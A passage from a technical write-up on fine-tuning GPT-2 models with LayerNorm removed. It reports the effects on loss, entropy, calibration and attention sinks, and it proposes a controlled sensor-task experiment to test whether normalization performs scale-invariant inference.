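| Large | 0.31 billion | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 0.41 billion | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

These losses were measured on the Pile, a mixed collection of texts, excluding sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning text. Compared with the control, removing LayerNorm raised the loss by about 0.06 nats in the two smaller models and by 0.01 to 0.02 in the larger ones. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

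The loss jumped after many of the removals, and some runs never recovered. Gradients exploded most often while Baroni and colleagues were removing the divisors on the value path. To prevent this, they added a penalty on tokens whose standard deviation differed from the average. An early version without the penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

The filtering hides a severe failure in GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm, which had an average loss of 130 nats on the unfiltered Pile, compared with 2.44 for the original. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused the high average. They contained characters such as tabs and form feeds that were missing from the fine-tuning text, and the loss on single tokens reached millions of nats. The median was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. A final LayerNorm makes such losses impossible because it limits the length of the vector that reaches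 the output matrix, and therefore the logits. Here the division prevents extreme overconfidence on unfamiliar input, though simply capping the logits would do the same.

### What changed inside the models

Entropy neurons act by raising the divisor in the final normalization layer, so they lost their function when that layer was removed, although they kept their large weights and small direct effect on the logits. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons reduced the entropy of the predictions by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%.

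The model also became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right, rose from about 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points.

The entropy-neuron account predicts this kind of damage, but the neurons explain only part of it. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three entropy neurons in the control version of GPT-2 Small, its entropy fell to that of the version without LayerNorm. Its loss remained about 0.06 lower, however, so something else was also wrong in the version without LayerNorm. In GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm, calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025, and entropy fell from 2.40 to 2.38. Entropy fell further in the control, to 2.36, so the drop is not evidence that the missing division lowered entropy.

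In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. Without LayerNorm, it was no longer unusually long, staying between 300 and 500 in every layer. This makes sense because a constant divisor would pass such a long vector on to each layer at its full size. The penalty on unequal standard deviations also encourages a shorter first-token vector, but the vector shrank in runs without the penalty too.

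Attention sinks decreased much less. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%. Most sinks in this model can therefore occur without an unusually long vector. The model still used softmax, which makes the attention weights add up to a fixed sum.

### What similar losses can show

Transformers that use DyT have performed well at up to 70 billion parameters, so a transformer can predict text well on average without a dedicated step that pools over features. This rules out the strongest claim, that prediction requires such a step.

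Models with LayerNorm may still use it. In the original GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues estimated how much each attention head directly affects the logits while holding the final divisor fixed. The estimates were off by an average of 49% of the true effect, so a head's influence on the divisor matters a great deal. During fine-tuning, other layers may have learned to do some of what the divisor did. In the networks of Mohammadpour and Franke, for example, a feed-forward layer could learn to strengthen the belief when both effects agree. GPT-2's quick recovery fits this explanation, but it would also fit if the model only had to adjust to inputs of a different size.

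The relevant mistakes can also have little effect on average loss. After three matching readings in the sensor task, using the plug-in estimate of 0.999 instead of the exact 0.87 adds 0.46 nats to the loss. If a language model made an error of this size in one in a hundred predictions, its average loss would rise by less than 0.005 nats, which could easily go unnoticed when training losses are compared to two decimal places.

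### A test that could decide

A better test would compare matched models on a task with a known posterior. LayerNorm pools over the features of one token, so each token should carry a vector of readings from one sensor. The readings scatter around 1 if a hidden bit has one value and around −1 if it has the other. The network has to combine the readings from several sensors and output the probability that the bit has a given value.

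The task would have two versions. In the first, the size of the noise is fixed and known. The log odds are then proportional to the sum of the readings, so doubling every reading should double the log odds, which raises a probability of 0.73 to 0.88. In the second version, each sensor reports in its own unknown unit, which multiplies signal and noise alike. If every doubling of the unit is equally probable, the exact answer averages over all possible units, and a probability of 0.73 should not change when the readings double.

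The experimenter would train models with LayerNorm, RMSNorm, DyT and a constant divisor on a moderate range of scales, then test them on much larger and smaller ones. If LayerNorm's division handles the unknown unit, the LayerNorm and RMSNorm models should stay close to the exact answer in the second version, and the other two should drift away from it. The normalized models should have no such advantage in the first version, where the overall scale is evidence. Even they would not be perfectly scale-invariant, because later layers have less influence on a residual stream with a larger norm.

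The score should be the divergence from the exact posterior at each scale. Expected calibration error alone is not enough, because a model whose output didn't depend on the readings could still be calibrated.

Each kind of model would need its own tuned learning rate and starting $\alpha$, and several runs from different random initial weights, so that differences in training stability don't distort the comparison. The models should also perform equally well within the training range before the experimenter changes the scale. Otherwise, a DyT model that had trained badly would look like one that could not perform inference.

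A further step would test whether a trained, normalized model needs the division or only uses it. The experimenter would replace the model's divisors with constants and measure its calibration immediately and again after fine-tuning. If calibration fell at first but recovered with fine-tuning, even at scales not used in fine-tuning, the model would have used the division but not needed it. If calibration recovered only at the scales used in fine-tuning, the other layers would not have taken over the inference.
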